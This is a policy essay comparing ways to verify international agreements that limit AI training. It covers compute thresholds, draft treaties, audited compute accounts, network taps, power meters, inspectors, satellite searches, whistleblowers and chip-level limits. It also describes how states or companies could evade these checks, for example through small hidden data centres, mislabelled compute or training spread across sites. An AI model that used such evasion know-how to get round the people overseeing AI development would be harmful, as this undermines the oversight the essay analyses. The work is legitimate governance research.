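The argument is stronger against a ban than against a reporting rule because a ban, unlike a reporting rule, stops the frontier from advancing while cheaper methods let more people reach it.

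The threshold for reporting large cash transactions isn't adjusted for inflation, so the duty to report has come to cover more transactions over time. Few people have protested, because banks file the reports without customers seeing them. People would surely notice an inspection of their home computer, and would probably resist it as they did the bank questions proposed in 1998 and the cloud identity checks of 2024.

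### Watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that inspection might have to cover everyone if the danger is great enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb at home. Inspecting laboratories would not help, because people could make the bombs elsewhere. If one in a million of the world's eight billion people wanted to use one, there would be 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight.

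Bostrom concludes that a civilisation with such a technology could survive only with extremely effective preventive policing, along with strong global governance if states were also a threat. He imagines everyone wearing a device that sends video and sound to software, which alerts officers to anything suspicious. He does not recommend building this system now, and he warns that a tyrant could take it over. But he argues that losing privacy would be less harmful than letting civilisation be destroyed, if no lesser measure could prevent that.

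That is hard to answer if the technology is cheap, devastating and impossible to defend against, but nobody has shown that AI trained on a few chips would be all three. Public support would also be hard to keep. A first disaster might create it, as the attacks of September 2001 did for identity checks at banks, but the surveillance would have to continue for decades with no visible result even if it worked. The phone-records programme lost support partly because it had produced so few results.

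### Restricting research instead of computers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. Barnett works there, as do Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would be led by the United States and China and would have no end date. Its limits are far below 10²⁶:

| Activity | Rule |
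|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Smaller training runs | Need inspectors' approval above 10²² operations |
| Owning AI chips | Clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s must be in declared, monitored sites |

The ban would apply to some models that already existed when MIRI wrote the draft, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster anyone could keep without monitoring, would need about a week to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold. Scher and colleagues chose this size partly because very few individuals own that many chips.

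The margin lasts only if methods don't improve. If they improved threefold a year, after two years the same 16 chips could match a model at today's banned level in 81 days. Lowering the limit to keep up would eventually mean monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

Scher and colleagues propose stopping the second step by restricting the research that makes it possible. Their treaty would prohibit or control work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Medical AI and other specialised uses would stay legal. To verify compliance, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies and about 70,000 people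 who attend the main conferences, both far smaller than the number of people who own a computer.

This is the only response that deals with the cause of the falling limit, but the people it does affect would face much more personal inspection. Officials would check what they study, teach and publish instead of how many chips they own. The draft's American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even when private citizens produce it. It is still unsettled whether this restriction violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

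The research ban could also widen. Its technical body may redraw the boundary of forbidden research, and in an emergency its director may change the limits at once for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree. The limit could not stay fixed for ever if the ban slowed progress without stopping it. If methods improved by only 20 per cent a year, then after a decade the permitted 16 chips could produce a model at today's banned level in about four months. Barnett acknowledges that a ban on human researchers would be much less useful if AI systems did the research themselves.

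### Living with widely available AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the attempt to keep powerful AI scarce, which they call non-proliferation. They argue that this approach becomes harsher and less effective as knowledge spreads and costs fall. It also concentrates AI in a few companies, so one failure can do more damage. They would rather make society resilient, so that it can absorb and limit the harm when someone misuses a model.

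In one of their examples, a model is asked to write a persuasive email, which could be for an advertisement or a fraud. The model lacks the information to distinguish the two, but an email filter has a better chance because it can check the sender and the link. Such defences work regardless of who owns the model, so they do not have to cover more people each time training gets cheaper.

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, adds a political reason. Oncologists, farmers and software developers all gain from better AI, and he thinks they are too numerous for any government to hold back development indefinitely. He also argues that international inspectors would have no facility to inspect, since a bedroom can serve as a laboratory. Barnett notes that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors would have facilities to inspect today, though they may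 not by the end of the ten-year calculation.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than the defence. Even where the defence eventually wins, attackers may get new tools first. This objection is serious for biology but weaker for software, where defenders can often use a model before its public release.

Resilience also requires some inspection. Koonin supports international rules that make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA against lists of dangerous sequences, which is effectively a know-your-customer rule. The advantage of screening is that far fewer people order DNA than own a computer, and cheaper AI training does not change that. Koonin recognises that screening would fail if AI could design dangerous sequences missing from the lists.

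### Buying a few years

A temporary regime could end before its limit applied to ordinary people. It would need to last long enough for researchers to make AI safer or for defences to improve, but it would not have to stay popular for decades.

How long it could last depends on how small a hidden data centre inspectors can find. Completing 10²⁶ operations within 100 days takes about 29,000 chips at the speed used above. As methods improve, a cheat needs fewer chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites of about 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

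| Chips needed for the same capability | Reached if compute needs fall 3 times a year | Reached if they fall 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | after 1 year | after 7 months |
| 1,000 | after 3.1 years | after 1.9 years |
| 100 | after 5.2 years | after 3.2 years |
| 1 | after 9.4 years | after 5.7 years |

On these figures, inspections confined to data centres could work for roughly two to five years. Spreading training over several sites would shorten that period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that a state could combine data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small ones from the start.

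Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reaches a similar range by a different method. In his model, two rival countries pause development while their stock of chips doubles every six months. If the country that is behind cheats, it needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. The other country has less time to react as the pause goes on, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out any agreement.

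These numbers are illustrative and rest on assumed benefits and costs. They also leave out the military secrets that inspections can reveal, and including those would shorten the period. Still, the numbers are a reason for concern about longer pauses. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan examines, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, nearly twice as long as his most favourable case.

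Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but doubt that it would be enough, because nobody knows how hard it is to make superhuman AI safe. Like a sunset clause, a fixed end date would reassure people that the inspections were temporary, but each side would also know when to be ready to race. If chips had kept accumulating during the pause, development would resume faster than before. The draft treaty would let the United States and China jointly cap chip production, which would slow Gan's clock and leave less hardware available when the pause ended.

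## AI verification designs compared

A pause on AI development would last only as long as each side could check the other, and even a modest reporting rule needs checks that people will accept for years. The record of earlier regimes suggests seven tests for such a check:

1. It reveals little beyond what inspectors need to judge compliance.
2. Those who inspect accept the same inspection.
3. Inspectors do not depend on an interested party, and they may use what they learn only for the inspection.
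4. A neutral decision-maker can review a demand before anyone is punished for refusing it.
5. It burdens few people.
6. It produces evidence of its benefits that outsiders can judge.
7. Legislators or treaty members can revise it, or have to renew it, at known times.

A regime can fail some of these tests and still last. American banks have reported cash transactions for more than fifty years despite little proof that the reports prevent crime. The tests are more useful for finding where opposition is likely to start than for predicting whether a regime will last.

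### Four claims and three timetables

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims that a government would want to confirm about a rival:

- its account of how it used its declared chips is true;
- those uses comply with the rules;
- its declared data centres did nothing else;
- it has no large undeclared data centres.

A government that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false accounts but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the regime is about 30 per cent reliable. Aiming several methods at the same weak point can raise that figure. Three methods that each catch half of violations would together catch 87.5 per cent if they fail independently.

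*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes pessimistic assumptions so that its conclusions would hold in a hostile world. Its timetable differs from those in the other two reports mainly because each report answers a slightly different question.

| Report | Main assumptions | Usable early | Needs more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | The rules cover thousands of chips running for months; states may try hard to hide violations | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Chip features, network taps and sensors, until engineers solve a list of open problems |
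| Harack and colleagues | Training can be spread over small sites; methods improve fast; treaties may cover even secret military uses | Agreements to pool AI resources | Rules on data-centre computing, which five years of serious effort could make verifiable |
| Scher and Thiergart | Governments strongly want an agreement; the likely cheats are well-funded states | Visits to count chips and install cameras | Most other methods, which need years of research |

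### Audited accounts of computing power

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a check that relies mainly on bookkeeping. They want to slow AI by having companies move compute from improving their models to serving customers. In their illustration, a company without limits spends 66 per cent of its compute on improving capabilities. Under a limit it spends 20 per cent, and 51 per cent goes to customers. The check has four steps:

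1. The company logs every job, with the type of chip, the time, the person or program responsible, and the model or data involved.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100 chip, and sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. It estimates idle time separately.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of, say, 30 projects from the "non-capabilities" group, drawn at random in proportion to their compute.
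4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample is good at catching large misstatements. If a tenth of the compute in that group really went to improving capabilities, 30 draws would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If the share were a fiftieth, the chance would be 45 per cent. Someone would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled, and Dean and Larsen admit that the line between capabilities and other research is hard to draw.

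They consider the basic method too weak for a company with strong reasons to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. The figure is an estimate, and its importance depends on the rule. Suppose it means 6 per cent of the total compute of a company with the equivalent of a million H100s. Then 60,000 chips could be doing something other than what the accounts say. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in

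10²⁶ ÷ (60,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or about 48 days.

Accounts of this quality could confirm a shift from 66 to 20 per cent but could not enforce a ban on large training runs.

The accounts can also miss work done on another firm's computers and deception by staff without the chief executive's knowledge. Dean and Larsen want false figures to carry legal liability, as false financial reports do. This would give executives a reason to check their own staff.

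The design does well on several tests because it affects few companies, produces public figures every fortnight and needs no new hardware, so regulators could change it easily. It does worst on independence, because the company writes the records and may choose who checks them, just as six companies will hire their own auditors by the end of December, according to Stan. It would be reciprocal only if Chinese companies published similar accounts that American auditors, or someone they trusted, could check.

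### Recording a data centre's traffic and power

A government that doubts a company's logs can collect its own evidence with a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing taps on the link between a data centre and the outside world. A machine there turns the traffic into hashes and records the time. A hash is a short string of characters that would be different if anyone altered the data, but it does not reveal the data. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes and ask the owner to show that the declared work produces matching traffic.

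Some designs check AI work by running samples of it again in a place where neither side can steal secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that doesn't need chips that both sides trust. Fast computers repeat the work, and separate, much simpler machines compare the results and control what leaves the room. Each side can then concentrate its security effort on the simple machines.

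Sampling limits how many records inspectors see. If 1 per cent of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including a false one, however large the data centre. If 0.1 per cent are false, the chance falls to 26 per cent. The method therefore suits rules about large training runs and would often miss small violations.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside link would initially cost less than 0.01 per cent of what the data centre costs, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the cables between chips would reveal more but have to handle far more traffic, so Cankaya expects a gradual introduction. Baker and colleagues add that the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips.

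Electrical measurements could provide a second source of evidence. Chips that train a model together repeat the same cycle of calculation, which gives their power use a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter, separate from the chips, that looks for this rhythm. Within a day, it found most training runs hidden among other declared work, despite many attempts at disguise. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current supplied to Nvidia's H200 chips, including recordings of training hidden in work declared as serving users. The meter's results are encouraging, but a state with years to study a detector would be harder to catch than the researchers' own test runs.

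Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a company could use mathematical proof, instead of measurement, to show that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic says such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI. But a proof about one answer does not show what the company's other chips were doing.

Much recent work concerns inference, or running a finished model. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on checks that confirm only that chips are running permitted models. Such checks suit a complete pause on training, but a complete pause would also stop harmless training on the monitored chips, which would give more people a reason to oppose it. A rule that allowed some training would be harder to check.

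Estimates of when these designs could work vary. Harack and colleagues think focused engineers might build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around such devices until researchers make substantial progress. Both can be right, since building a device is much quicker than showing that a hostile state cannot fool it. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. The field is also small. Perrigo (2026) reports on a small group of engineers developing the technology in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, and a workshop in May drew just over 100 people, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

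If the engineering works, the tap design would do best on secrecy and reciprocity, because both sides could install identical devices with published designs. Its legal position is less certain because a tap records continuously, which leaves a judge no single request to review. The law would have to specify the sampling method in advance. Taps also monitor only the data centres they are attached to.

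### Inspectors and automatic triggers

Inspections could start sooner than any of these devices could be used, because they depend more on access than on new technology. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could visit data centres immediately to count the chips and install cameras that would show whether any left the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections.

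Inspectors can verify a limit on the number of chips, or confirm that a data centre is switched off, on their own. To verify a rule about training, they also need records or sensors, because counting chips does not show what the chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that owners switch off any hardware whose use nobody can verify. This rule is expensive for owners, but anyone can understand it.

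Visits also expose more than a tap does, because inspectors see the building, its guards and its location. Resident inspectors would see even more, but they would notice changes that periodic visits would miss. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI chips away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors have less to discover. They also want researchers to explore whether armed forces could use monitored chips in sealed containers that can be moved to secret locations.

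Hiring inspectors would be hard. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which governments could afford but might struggle to defend. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would need new procedures far more often than the OPCW has needed them.

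The same researchers, from the Alva Myrdal Centre, propose inspections that can start without one government accusing another. The need for such an accusation has kept the chemical treaty's challenge inspection unused. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, along with readings that companies volunteered. An anomaly above an agreed level would automatically trigger an inspection. Governments could still request inspections, and the largest sites would get routine visits.

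Automatic triggers would remove the accusation but add false alarms. Suppose the network monitors 200 data centres and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any week. Inspectors would make about 104 unnecessary visits a year, compared with the 18 visits a year allowed under New START. A less sensitive trigger would cause fewer visits but miss more violations. Members would therefore have to agree on how much doubt to accept, the same political judgement that Daley sees in the test-ban dispute. A government with something to hide could still refuse to admit inspectors.

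Baker and colleagues propose a gentler sequence of responses to ambiguous signals. The inspecting side could ask for an explanation, then investigate a narrow question, and only later demand a temporary halt or impose a partial penalty. Combined with automatic triggers, this would spare most innocent owners a visit, but it would also give guilty owners more time.

### Searches for undeclared sites

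Taps, accounts and routine visits depend on knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is most likely to fail at finding hidden data centres. Satellites can usually find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, because these draw around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test, a program that analysed satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings, and even large ones may be missed if they are deliberately concealed. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study that used public information, so intelligence agencies may do better.

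Sales records fill part of the gap. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, although it had located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think better research could trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. If one owner had all of these, which is very unlikely, that owner could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

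Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them, so inspectors could track new chips from the start. Inspectors would then need searches mainly when an agreement began, to find chips that companies had already sold.

Satellites burden nobody on the ground and reveal little that a rival doesn't already know, but few countries have good ones. Searches also rely on intelligence agencies, which are the least independent inspectors and seldom explain how they know something. There may be up to 1,325 known data centres above 10 megawatts, but millions of commercial customers use about a hundredth of that much power. Searching electricity records for small sites would therefore put many innocent businesses under suspicion, and falling compute thresholds would increase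 the pressure to do so.

### What employees know

A large violation needs accomplices, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom companies named as contributors to their models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With ten carefully chosen people, it would be under 10 per cent.

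In the design by Baker and colleagues, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had told the inspectors. They would meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a state to stop an employee from talking, and they could report anonymously, perhaps for a reward. Inspectors could also interview staff using a fixed list of questions, to protect unrelated secrets. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

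Relying on employees to disclose violations needs little preparation, and employees can reveal attempts to defeat any other check. This design would fail if a government confined the work to a small, loyal group. The number of people who know about a project could also shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

A voluntary programme for a few thousand specialists is much less intrusive than the reporting duty that put off many Europeans in 1958. However, the same rules would probably yield less information from authoritarian states, where engineers risk more by speaking. The benefits would also be hard to show publicly, since details of a successful report might identify the person who made it.

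### Limits built into or around the chips

Chips could give the most complete evidence of what they compute. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved basic software, and that software could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Confidential computing, which already exists on some leading chips, lets two parties use their data together without showing it to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined to run private safety tests.

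Hardware can also limit what a group of chips can do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Text answers could pass through the slow connection, but the much larger updates needed to train a model across many groups could not. Inspectors would have to guard the cables but would not need to see any code, and the design would probably require only minor changes to existing equipment.

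New features inside the chip would take longer. Harack and colleagues estimate several years before enough new chips are in use, and point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Security flaws are also common, and Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 in Intel's and AMD's protective features in 2024. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate security processor in a tamper-resistant case might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

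Automatic limits leave little room for legal review, because a chip can stop working before its owner gets a hearing. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches, which go much further than the location checks now before Congress. Joint control over shutdowns would reduce the danger. Reciprocity is harder to achieve while each side has to trust chips that the other side's companies designed.

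### The designs side by side

The ratings below are judgements. They assume that each design works as intended and that a law or treaty supports it.

| Test | Compute accounts | Taps and re-runs | Inspectors | Searches | Staff reports | Chip limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes few secrets | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Reciprocal | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
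| Independent, limited purpose | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Open to legal review | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Burdens few people | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| Visible evidence of benefit | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Easy to revise or renew | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
| **Readiness** | Soon | Months to years | Now | Now for large sites | Now | Years for new chips |
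| **Most likely to miss** | Mislabelled or outside work | Small violations, undeclared sites | What the chips compute | Small or concealed sites | Work by a few loyal people | Older or compromised chips |

Accounts and visiting inspectors score well partly because they rely less on technology. They cannot verify a strict limit on training by themselves, but taps and re-runs might. A government could therefore start with accounts and visits and add devices as they are shown to work. This early regime would suit a reporting rule better than a ban.

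### Checks that few people understand

The tools that protect secrets best may be the hardest to defend in public. An inspector counting missiles is easy to picture, but few people can explain why a string of characters from a network tap should be reassuring. Opponents could call the equipment a sham or a spying device, and its supporters would need mathematics to rebut them.

People rely on technology they don't understand. Harack and colleagues note that cryptography already supports verification across the internet. Few people who use it to pay a bill could explain how it works. Trust also depends on who runs a system, as the objections to Clipper's key holders showed. Public tests would also help. Baker and colleagues suggest an international contest in which experts try to defeat the tools, which would give voters a result they could understand.

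These replies are persuasive as long as the equipment detects nothing wrong. After an alarm, the accused government would say the statistics were mistaken, and much of the public would believe whichever side it already trusted. Inspectors who could go and look, and explain in ordinary language what they found, would be more convincing than a second calculation. That is a reason to keep human inspectors even if automatic checks become more accurate.

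### Verification without a shared interest in restraint

A more basic objection is that no design can survive if one rival wants to race. New START lost its inspections even though they had been tested. Harack and colleagues concede that AI computing will stay largely unverifiable without political will, and Scher and Thiergart assume that governments have it. Even those who favour restraint disagree about its terms. Only four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared name a limit on training, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

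Coe and Vaynman argue that if governments want restraint but fear being cheated, better verification can make a deal possible. It can also make a deal less disruptive. David (in Somerville) argues that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would let them reopen. Researchers can work on verification without waiting for their governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who come from both countries and elsewhere, discuss how to turn shared goals into claims that each side could check.

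None of these verification designs gives a government a reason for restraint, and no device can stop a government from expelling the inspectors and unplugging the taps. Other governments would know at once if it did. If it then began a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, they would have about a month to respond before the run finished.
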